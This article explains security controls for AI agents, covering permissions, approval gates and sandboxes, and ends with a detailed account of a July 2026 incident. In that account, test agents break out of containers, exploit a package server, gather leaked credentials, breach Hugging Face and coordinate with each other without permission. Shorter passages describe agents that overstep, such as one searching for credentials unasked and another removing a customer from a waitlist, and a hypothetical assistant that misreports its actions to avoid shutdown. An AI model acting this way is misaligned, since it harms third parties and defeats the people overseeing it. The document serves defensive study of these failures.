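# Security controls for AI agents: permissions, sandboxes and approvals when the agent reasons for itself

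## What is different about securing a program that decides for itself what to do?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. To write software, sort support tickets, keep calendars or book things online, an agent needs access to files, accounts or networks. Security controls limit that access and what the agent can do with it. Most come from older computer security: permissions, sandboxes, and points where an action waits for someone's approval. Engineers designed these measures to guard against intruders and faulty programs. An agent adds another source of harm because it picks its own steps, and a step chosen to carry out its task can still delete the wrong file or send a document to the wrong person.

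### One turn of the loop

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, imagine an AI assistant that must write a report from approved records, pass the draft to a reviewer, and send the result to one named recipient. The user states the goal, but nobody specifies the steps for reaching it.

Between the user and the model sits the harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's prompt and tools and carries out its requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and other agents run on some version of it:

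1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's goal.
2. The model reads the prompt and generates text. It may first write out its reasoning, the so-called chain of thought. What follows is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command or send an email.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the prompt.
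4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the model can revise its plan in light of what came back.

The model may make hundreds of tool calls before it ends its turn with a message to the user. In the report task, the assistant might list the records first and find far more material than the user suggested. Its next call depends on what it found, and no programmer specified that call in advance. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) treats this repetition as a risk in itself, because each pass is another chance for the model to reason badly, drift from what the user meant, or let someone else's text take over the plan, and the errors can compound.

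The model only produces text. Every effect on the outside world goes through the harness or a tool, so that is a natural place to put a check. The harness also describes the limits to the model in text. Codex, for example, inserts a message that explains which files and networks the agent may use and when it should ask permission. But that message only describes the sandbox around the shell in which Codex runs commands. Bolin points out that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A model can therefore be given an accurate description of its sandbox and still have tools that work outside it.

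### Controls on actions and controls on reasoning

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that security engineers still cite, describes a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who knows who has authority to enter. Access control is the equivalent of the guard. It is a set of rules about who may do what to which resource, checked before use. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach, though agents got out of such environments in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. An approval gate holds an action until a person or another model allows it.

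All of these are execution controls, which limit what an agent's actions can do, whatever the reasoning behind them. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks any purchase above $500 and requires the user's confirmation for anything between $100 and $500. The rule applies whether the agent is buying for a good reason, for a bad one, or because of an instruction it picked up from a web page.

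Reasoning-level controls act earlier. Some change how the agent plans or what it tends to do, such as training a model to disregard commands it finds inside documents. Others use what the agent's reasoning shows, such as a monitor that reads the chain of thought for signs of trouble. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between an agent's cognitive autonomy (reasoning, memory, planning) and its execution autonomy (the use of tools). It says that where the two meet, the risk goes from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong".

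Fixed rules and model-based defences partly cover each other's weaknesses. A fixed rule takes little account of context. If an agent sends an email just after reading a document, the email may contain the summary the user asked for, or it may leak the document to an attacker, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the two cases. A model can weigh the context, but its judgement is not guaranteed to be right, and a new type of attack may fool it. Google therefore uses both, as Díaz and colleagues explain.

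The distinction between deterministic software and model-based judgement is not quite the same as the distinction between controls on actions and controls on reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a second model allows or blocks tool calls. That model is as fallible as any other, but it controls actions. Anthropic says a developer would want both controls on actions and controls on reasoning, because the first can still block a model that hides its bad intentions, and the second may catch a model whose individual actions all look harmless.

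### What conventional security takes for granted

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles come up in almost every discussion of agents. Least privilege means that a program or user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Complete mediation means that every access to every protected object is checked. They argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accident or error, a reason that suits agents rather well. They also warned about reusing the result of an earlier check to gain speed, since authority may have changed in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, repeats that warning for agents. If a system evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, someone can later exploit an "allow" that is out of date.

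To apply either principle, an engineer needs to know certain things about the program.

One difference is that an agent's actions can't all be listed in advance. In a conventional system, programmers fix the control flow in code, including the order of operations and which component calls which. A reviewer can read the code, work out what access the program needs and grant only that. An agent, as Zhou and Zhang observe, assembles its control flow from natural-language text while it runs. There is therefore no complete list of operations at deployment from which to derive its permissions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be predictable at deployment, which they treat as an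 open question. Complete mediation, which requires checking every access, also becomes harder because one tool call can trigger effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the original call may not cover them.

Conventional security also keeps instructions apart from data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Developers can now prevent this by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. No equivalent exists for a language model, which receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide text in their CV telling the model to approve the application,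 and the model may comply. Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into acting for them. David C calls language models inherently confusable, doubts that a complete fix will ever come, and would put more effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

Access control attaches permissions to an account, and it works best when the account has a known purpose. If a payroll program starts opening engineering drawings, something has plainly gone wrong. But an agent may work on its user's email in the morning and the user's code in the afternoon, using the user's own authority for both. Its credentials show on whose behalf it acts, but not whether a given action serves the task. Díaz and colleagues therefore want permissions to follow the user's current request, so that an agent helping with creative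 writing cannot delete files.

Of these lost assumptions, fixed control flow seems the most important. Prompt injection, which gets most of the attention, comes from the missing boundary between instructions and data, but an agent can choose a harmful step without reading any hostile text. How new this makes the problem is debatable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong inside existing security frameworks. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised in 1975 that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user, and that letting running programs request changes to authority makes protection much more complex. That used to be an awkward special case, but with agents it arises in everyday use.

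*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything executes it. This rule is sound but incomplete, because a command can be well formed and within the agent's permissions and still not be what the user wanted.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model.

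An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo. The account mentions no attacker. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user authorised, taken to complete the task and without hostile instructions. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Such behaviour is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and looks like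 ordinary problem-solving that went on too long.

An honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, also involves no attacker. Díaz and colleagues imagine a user who says "email Mike about the project update" and an agent that sends confidential material to the wrong Mike.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and those instructions divert it from the user's task. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

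A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, even without an attacker. In a partly hypothetical example, an assistant that looks after office computers might find a security flaw and conceal it, or misreport its actions to avoid being shut off. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. The Australian Signals Directorate says that some AI systems have demonstrated a capacity for strategic deception. Both statements can be true, because a system capable of deception may never use that capacity in ordinary work. The two organizations also define misalignment differently. The Directorate classifies the gym booking as "goal misalignment", but under Anthropic's definition the agent was overeager, because it was pursuing its user's goal.

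The list omits cases where the attacker is the user, giving the agent instructions they have no right to give. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The cause makes little difference to an execution control because, as Anthropic notes, the defence in all four cases is to block the action. But it matters a good deal to any control that looks for an attacker, since that control will find one only in cases of prompt injection.

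### Decisions nobody made in advance

The user who asked for the report has given the agent a grant, meaning part of the user's authority, for this task and under set conditions. Here the grant covers the approved records, the named recipient, and delivery after review. The harness will probably offer the agent tools that can do much more than that. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is authorised to take.

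Now the assistant starts to choose. It can analyse the records on the user's machine or send them to a hosted service, which may well be quicker but would give another organisation the records. It could also retrieve a broader dataset than the task needs, perhaps because a fuller report seems better. It hands the draft to a second agent for review, which exposes the contents to another party with its own identity and credentials.

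The agent then needs an address. A trusted directory lists Alice as the partner contact, and the grant permits sending to her. One of the retrieved documents contains a request to copy in Bob as well. Whether a colleague wrote that line to be helpful or an attacker planted it makes no difference to authorisation. The agent can use the directory for information about a recipient the user has already allowed, but nobody gave the document authority to add a new one.

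The assistant faces further choices as time passes. The reviewer may withdraw approval while the message is waiting in a queue, or Alice's contact details may change. If the mail service never confirms delivery, the assistant has to decide whether to resend the report without knowing whether the first copy arrived.

A more careful user could have settled some of this beforehand, but settling all of it would require knowing what the records contain and which services are available, and finding that out is part of the agent's job. A grant of permission therefore has to let the agent discover these things while limiting what it may do as a result. Permission for one step also does not carry over to the next, since access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. A good result does not prove that the agent stayed within its permissions. If it uploads the records to an outside service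 and the finished report reaches Alice on time, the user sees a completed task and may never learn of the disclosure.

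## Can permissions confine an agent that chooses its own plan?

The simplest way to keep the report assistant from uploading records to an outside service is to make sure it has no credential the service would accept. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, no matter how it reasons or how good it is at evasion. This is the strongest argument for permissions, but it is hard to decide which credentials to withhold when nobody yet knows what steps the agent will take.

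### From the user's authority to a single tool call

An agent first needs an identity, so that a mail server or database can tell who is calling and on whose behalf. According to guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a common mistake is failing to pass on the user's identity, so that every call runs with the agent's own permissions. An employee without access to the salary files could then get their contents by asking an agent that has access. Microsoft (2026) warns that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity and authorisation models.

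The agent also needs a credential that carries some of the user's authority. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, and each scope allows a fixed set of operations, such as reading calendar events. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes.

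A policy then sets the rules for a particular agent or task, and software checks each tool call against the policy before the call goes through. It may check only the tool's name, or also the arguments the agent has filled in, such as the recipient, file path or amount. The arguments matter because a rule that allows "send email" by name alone allows an email to anyone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which by default control what tools an agent has but do not authorise each call.

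Least privilege can fail at other points too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would apply it by restricting which tools an agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and limiting the tool's arguments, the data it returns, and any authority a sub-agent receives.

### Scopes, calls and resources

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, build on the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent starts with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists its intended tool calls, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

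Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it allows, so broad scopes are expensive. The user can then allow the selected scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them.

MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks every call against the permissions for that session and adds the real credentials only if the call passes. If the agent received the real credentials after submitting a harmless plan, it could use them to carry out a different one.

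The solver is useful because scopes overlap in confusing ways. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available by more than one route. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same job to language models, commercial models found the minimal permissions in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. They also applied the solver to connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission for 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions let it modify and delete emails, although its interface advertised read-only functions. MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's habits.

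However, counting operations is a crude way to measure risk. A scope that permits deletion gets the same score as one that permits reading if both allow the same number of operations. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another scoring method, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that they do not discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie, the solver may choose between them for reasons that do not matter to the user.

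Scopes are also coarse. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) instead uses rules about tool names and arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email, and the initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes a wider policy that lets the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

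Each policy P defines a set of allowed calls, A(P). When the language model proposes a new policy P′, an SMT solver (a program that settles logical questions mechanically) checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Any expansion needs someone's approval, so even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the policy, it cannot expand the agent's authority without that approval.

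Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in everyday office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions.

In these main tests, the approver accepted every expansion. Shi and colleagues did this to represent a careless user, which is a fair worst case, but it meant the rule about expansions had no effect on the results. The protection came from a language model writing sensible policies and from the mechanical check on each call. When a security-conscious reviewer removed inappropriate rules, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. The gain also depends on the agent's model. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% with it. Both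 benchmarks measure prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about an agent that oversteps on its own initiative.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource itself. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as "calendar events in June 2026" with "read". Resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers its months. The application's developer supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs, and AC4A blocks the call unless the agent's existing permissions cover everything it needs. The same permissions work for browser agents, because AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent may not use.

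In a demonstration of AC4A with Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. An agent with permission to search flights could not book one until the user allowed that specific booking, and even then it could not read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and report no benchmark score, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how well agents would perform under it. They consider the mapping from calls to resources their biggest practical limitation. If a developer's function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads part of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit.

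All three systems still need someone to decide what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds, some of whom wrote reusable "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for kinds of consequence. The users who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which put off most decisions until the agent asked. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions outside the user's request. Users had approved 133 of these, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

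### The smallest permissions for the wrong plan

A solver can find the smallest set of permissions for a plan without asking whether it is a good plan. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses what to do. If π is a plan, A(π) the permissions it requires and G the permissions available under the current grant, the agent should look for a plan such that

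A(π) ⊆ G

which means that everything the plan needs lies within the grant.

For the report task, suppose G allows the assistant to read the approved records, process them on the user's machine, show the draft to the reviewer and send the reviewed report to Alice. A plan that does only these things satisfies the condition. Another plan retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service before the review, so it needs two permissions outside G, one to read the extra data and one to disclose data to the service.

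Suppose both plans would produce an adequate report, but the agent submits only the second. A system like MiniScope would correctly calculate that the plan needs the extra permissions and ask the user for them. The user would not learn from the request that the first plan exists. Zhou and Zhang want the planner to look first for a plan that meets a quality threshold within the permissions already granted, and to request more only if it finds none. Since the agent may have to explore before it can compare plans, they suggest authorising limited exploration first and the rest later.

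The condition only rules plans out. If the user had also included the hosted service and the broader dataset in G, both plans would satisfy the condition, and the agent could choose the more intrusive one.

Some AI agents choose higher-privilege tools when lower-privilege ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could do the job alone. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while a lower-privilege one was still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

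Tool failures made this worse, even for a careful model. Yang and colleagues had the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as dropped connections. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it used one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent trying to finish its task may wrongly treat a temporary error as a reason to use an administrator's tool.

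One likely reason is that the planner has no information about privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that systems enforce privilege when the agent acts but do not include it as a variable in planning. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a privilege class and cost to each tool's description and tested the same 544 scenarios. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the standard tools. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

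There may not be a single least-privileged plan either. One plan might need access to sensitive files on the user's machine, while another might send less-sensitive data to an outside company, and neither set of permissions contains the other. Zhou and Zhang would present such plans with their trade-offs and leave the choice to policy or the user.

### How "send this to Alice" becomes "send mail"

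Suppose the agent has picked a suitable plan, and the user has approved sending one summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the credential the system then issues for the mail service carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent addresses the summary to Bob, the mail service will accept the credential and deliver the message. No component has broken its own rules, but the user's limit is not enforced because the credential doesn't include it.

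Zhou and Zhang state the requirement that this system violates:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow, α translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. "Deliver S to Bob" is in the set on the left but not in the set on the right. The condition is deliberately one-sided, so a system that blocks some permitted messages still satisfies it, though it does less useful work, while a system that allows even one forbidden message does not.

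MiniScope can lose such a limit because OAuth scopes often can't express it. The usual Slack permission, for instance, allows messages to anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues say their system could also check recipients, but they kept permissions coarse by default because they feared that users shown very detailed requests would approve everything. Progent can restrict a call to one recipient if the tool does what its name and arguments suggest. AC4A relies on the developer's mapping.

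A tool can also change what it does while keeping the same name and arguments. If it starts forwarding data to another company, a rule based only on the name and arguments will still allow its calls. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which state explicitly what a tool may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may alter. Someone would have to keep these contracts up to date, including for outside services whose code only the provider can inspect.

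### One item, two buyers

Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user receives two items. Checking either agent's credential would not have revealed the problem, because the user's limit applies to the whole task.

Zhou and Zhang's solution is a shared record. Agent A reserves the single permitted item before buying it, and agent B then finds that none are left. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could see one item remaining and go ahead with the purchase.

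*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that when an agent delegates a subtask, it also proposes, in the same decision, how much authority to pass on. The paper's system, CapScope, sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent has seen any text from the code repository or any tool output, and sub-agents can only receive authority from under that ceiling. The ceiling doesn't track how many purchases have been made, though, so the two buyers would still need the shared record.

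A timeout causes similar trouble with only one buyer. Agent A submits its order and gets no reply. The shop may have completed the purchase or never received the order, so if A tries again, the user could end up with two items. Engineers usually deal with this by giving the operation an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. This works when software repeats the same request, but an agent may respond to the timeout with a new plan, such as splitting the order or using a different tool, and the new request will not match the old identifier.

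The workflow therefore has to treat the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened. If it releases the reservation too early, another agent may buy a second item, and if it holds the reservation indefinitely, it may block useful work. Cancelling the grant in the meantime prevents another attempt, but it does not recall the order already submitted or show whether that order succeeded. A refund can compensate for an extra purchase, but there is no comparable remedy once a confidential document has reached the wrong person.

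### What separation of duties costs

Financial controls have long barred the person who proposes a payment from also approving it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate outside the model allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes that the gate examined. Jing added both restrictions after tests in which one earlier version accepted the same approval twice and another ran a file that had changed since its approval.

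Jing assumed that the agent was the adversary and that it could grant its own requests whenever the gate required human approval. When the agent's commands ran directly, 98.3% of its attempts to carry out forbidden actions succeeded. A gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full arrangement of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox lowered the rate to 7.7%. The permission controls accounted for much of the reduction, but without the sandbox almost a third of the attempts still succeeded.

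The controls caused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%) to fail. The gate refused none of them, but it allowed work in a temporary area that the sandbox had closed off, so the permitted actions failed. This looks more like a configuration error than an unavoidable effect of security.

The 7.7% comes partly from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the ones the model had predicted. The close match between the totals is therefore weak support for the model. Jing also did the study alone on one Windows machine, so its ranking of the controls is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

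As a comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before anything dangerous and had each judge 150 cases five times. Even with the randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. "A single run is not a measurement," Jing writes. A fixed gate gives the same result whenever it receives the same action under the same policy. But the agent may propose a different action next time, and where a language model writes the policy, as in Progent, the rules may differ too. Tests of a complete system therefore need repeating even if its final check is deterministic.

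### Damage within the grant

Permissions prevent some of the harm from each of the four causes that Anthropic lists (overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment) by blocking actions that need access the agent doesn't have. Sharma and Grossman note that AC4A blocks overreach without distinguishing accidental from malicious attempts. The overeager agent that looked for other credentials after a login error would have found none if they had been out of its reach.

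The evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others. Progent's benchmarks cover prompt injection, and Jing's hostile agent roughly approximates a misaligned one. For overeagerness and honest mistakes, the evidence comes from AC4A's demonstrations and Yan's study, whose participants approved most of the overreach themselves.

A permission check allows any action within the permission granted, including one the user didn't intend. Suppose a user gives an agent write access to a date in the calendar so that it can move a meeting. In AC4A the permission lasts until someone removes it, and Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that the agent could later use it to delete a different event on that date. A permission that expires after one use would prevent the later deletion, but the agent could still use it on the wrong event. Zhu and colleagues likewise offer no protection against a misled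 agent that makes a different call within the same scope, or the same call with different arguments.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. An assistant allowed to read confidential files and send reports to Alice can put confidential material in a report, and each call will pass its own check. Information-flow systems such as CaMeL address this by tracking where data came from.

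Narrower permissions limit such damage, but an agent with permission to rearrange a calendar can also ruin it. The user could permit only one operation with every argument fixed in advance, but they would then have done the planning they wanted the agent to do.

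## What do sandboxes stop, and how did they fail in 2026?

A permission check covers only the requests that pass through it. An agent that can run commands can open files, start programs and make network connections, and nobody can write a rule for each of these in advance. A sandbox limits what the whole environment can reach, whatever the agent runs inside it. In Jing's tests, a sandbox stopped most of the forbidden actions that got past the other controls. But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no internet access.

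### The layers of a sandbox

Engineers usually build a sandbox out of several layers, because each contains a different kind of damage.

The simplest layer limits a single process, or running program. For example, the operating system can stop the process from writing outside a chosen folder or using the network. This takes little enough computing power for an agent on someone's laptop, and it contains ordinary accidents such as a delete command aimed at the wrong folder. However, the process still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. The kernel enforces the limits, so a flaw in it can let a program escape them.

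A container gives a group of processes their own files, process list and network settings. An agent can install software, break things and delete everything in a container, and the engineers can then throw the container away. Containers on one machine still share a kernel, so they have the same weak point.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer. To get further, it has to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the simulation, which usually exposes less code to attack. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, and the extra memory and delays add up when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

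These layers protect the machine, but an agent that cannot escape its virtual machine can still send a confidential file to a stranger if the virtual machine has an internet connection. A separate control on outbound traffic therefore restricts which addresses the environment can contact. This control should run outside the environment, because an agent with full control of the environment can change any rules stored there.

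An environment with no outside connections would be safest, but most useful work needs some. The report assistant has to reach a mail service. An agent that writes software has to install packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on.

In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes a common compromise between isolation and internet access. Its research environment ran agents in containers inside virtual machines and controlled the network separately. Agents were not supposed to contact public package registries directly. They used an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. Some workloads could also fetch web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

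This leaves the agent with one possible destination, the package server, instead of a huge number. But the package server is connected to the internet, so an agent that can make it contact an address of the agent's choosing is effectively online. Many agents also shared the same server and credential. The network boundary was therefore only as strong as the package server, a large and complicated program built mainly to distribute software.

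### Which safeguards were off

The incident happened during runs of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI provides to customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company did not run its monitors for model reasoning on these evaluations.

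About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to customers.

Removing safeguards for such a test is reasonable, since testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to try. But removing them left isolation as the main barrier between the agents and everyone else.

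### From the package server to Hugging Face

The failures began in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to make the package server fetch them and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded by using a request-forgery flaw, which lets someone make a server send requests on their behalf. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had also begun to communicate through the server. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but OpenAI says their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the next alarm in July.

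On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a different flaw, in how the server renewed access tokens, and gained administrator access to it. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan for network services that respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity may have looked normal to them because the test asks agents to hack.

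The run continued until heavy agent activity brought the server down late on 4 July. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, it blocked the vulnerable functions and removed the shared credential from new workloads. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

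This was a fairly good repair by the standards of ordinary IT, but it lasted less than two days. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through it again. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about but kept a package server that was reachable both by the agents and from the internet.

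On 9 July, two agents, working independently, broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines around them. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, and the outbound controls blocked it as designed. It got out by exploiting weaknesses in the package server, using the opening that OpenAI had left in those controls for packages.

Even if the agents were given no credentials, once online they could find some of the many that other people have accidentally exposed on the internet. On 10 July, an agent found 14 in a public dataset on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. All 14 allowed changes to their owners' accounts, and the agent passed them on to the other agents.

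On 11 July, agents used such credentials, together with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, to run commands on its production servers. It took them less than 13 hours to get from one server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had:

- run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one production machine
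- obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories

They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal's own platform was not breached. They stored files in an account belonging to a user of another, unnamed service. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

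### How late OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package server's accounts. The same day, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container on a machine that hosted the package server. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that afternoon.

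On 20 July, responders made the connection to Hugging Face when they found its credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI published the news on 21 July.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, 23 days after the port-sweep alert, and almost eight weeks after agents in training first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring did produce alerts, on 27 June and 5 July, but the staff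 who received them treated them as a problem with one server, and nobody connected them with what the other team had seen in May.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

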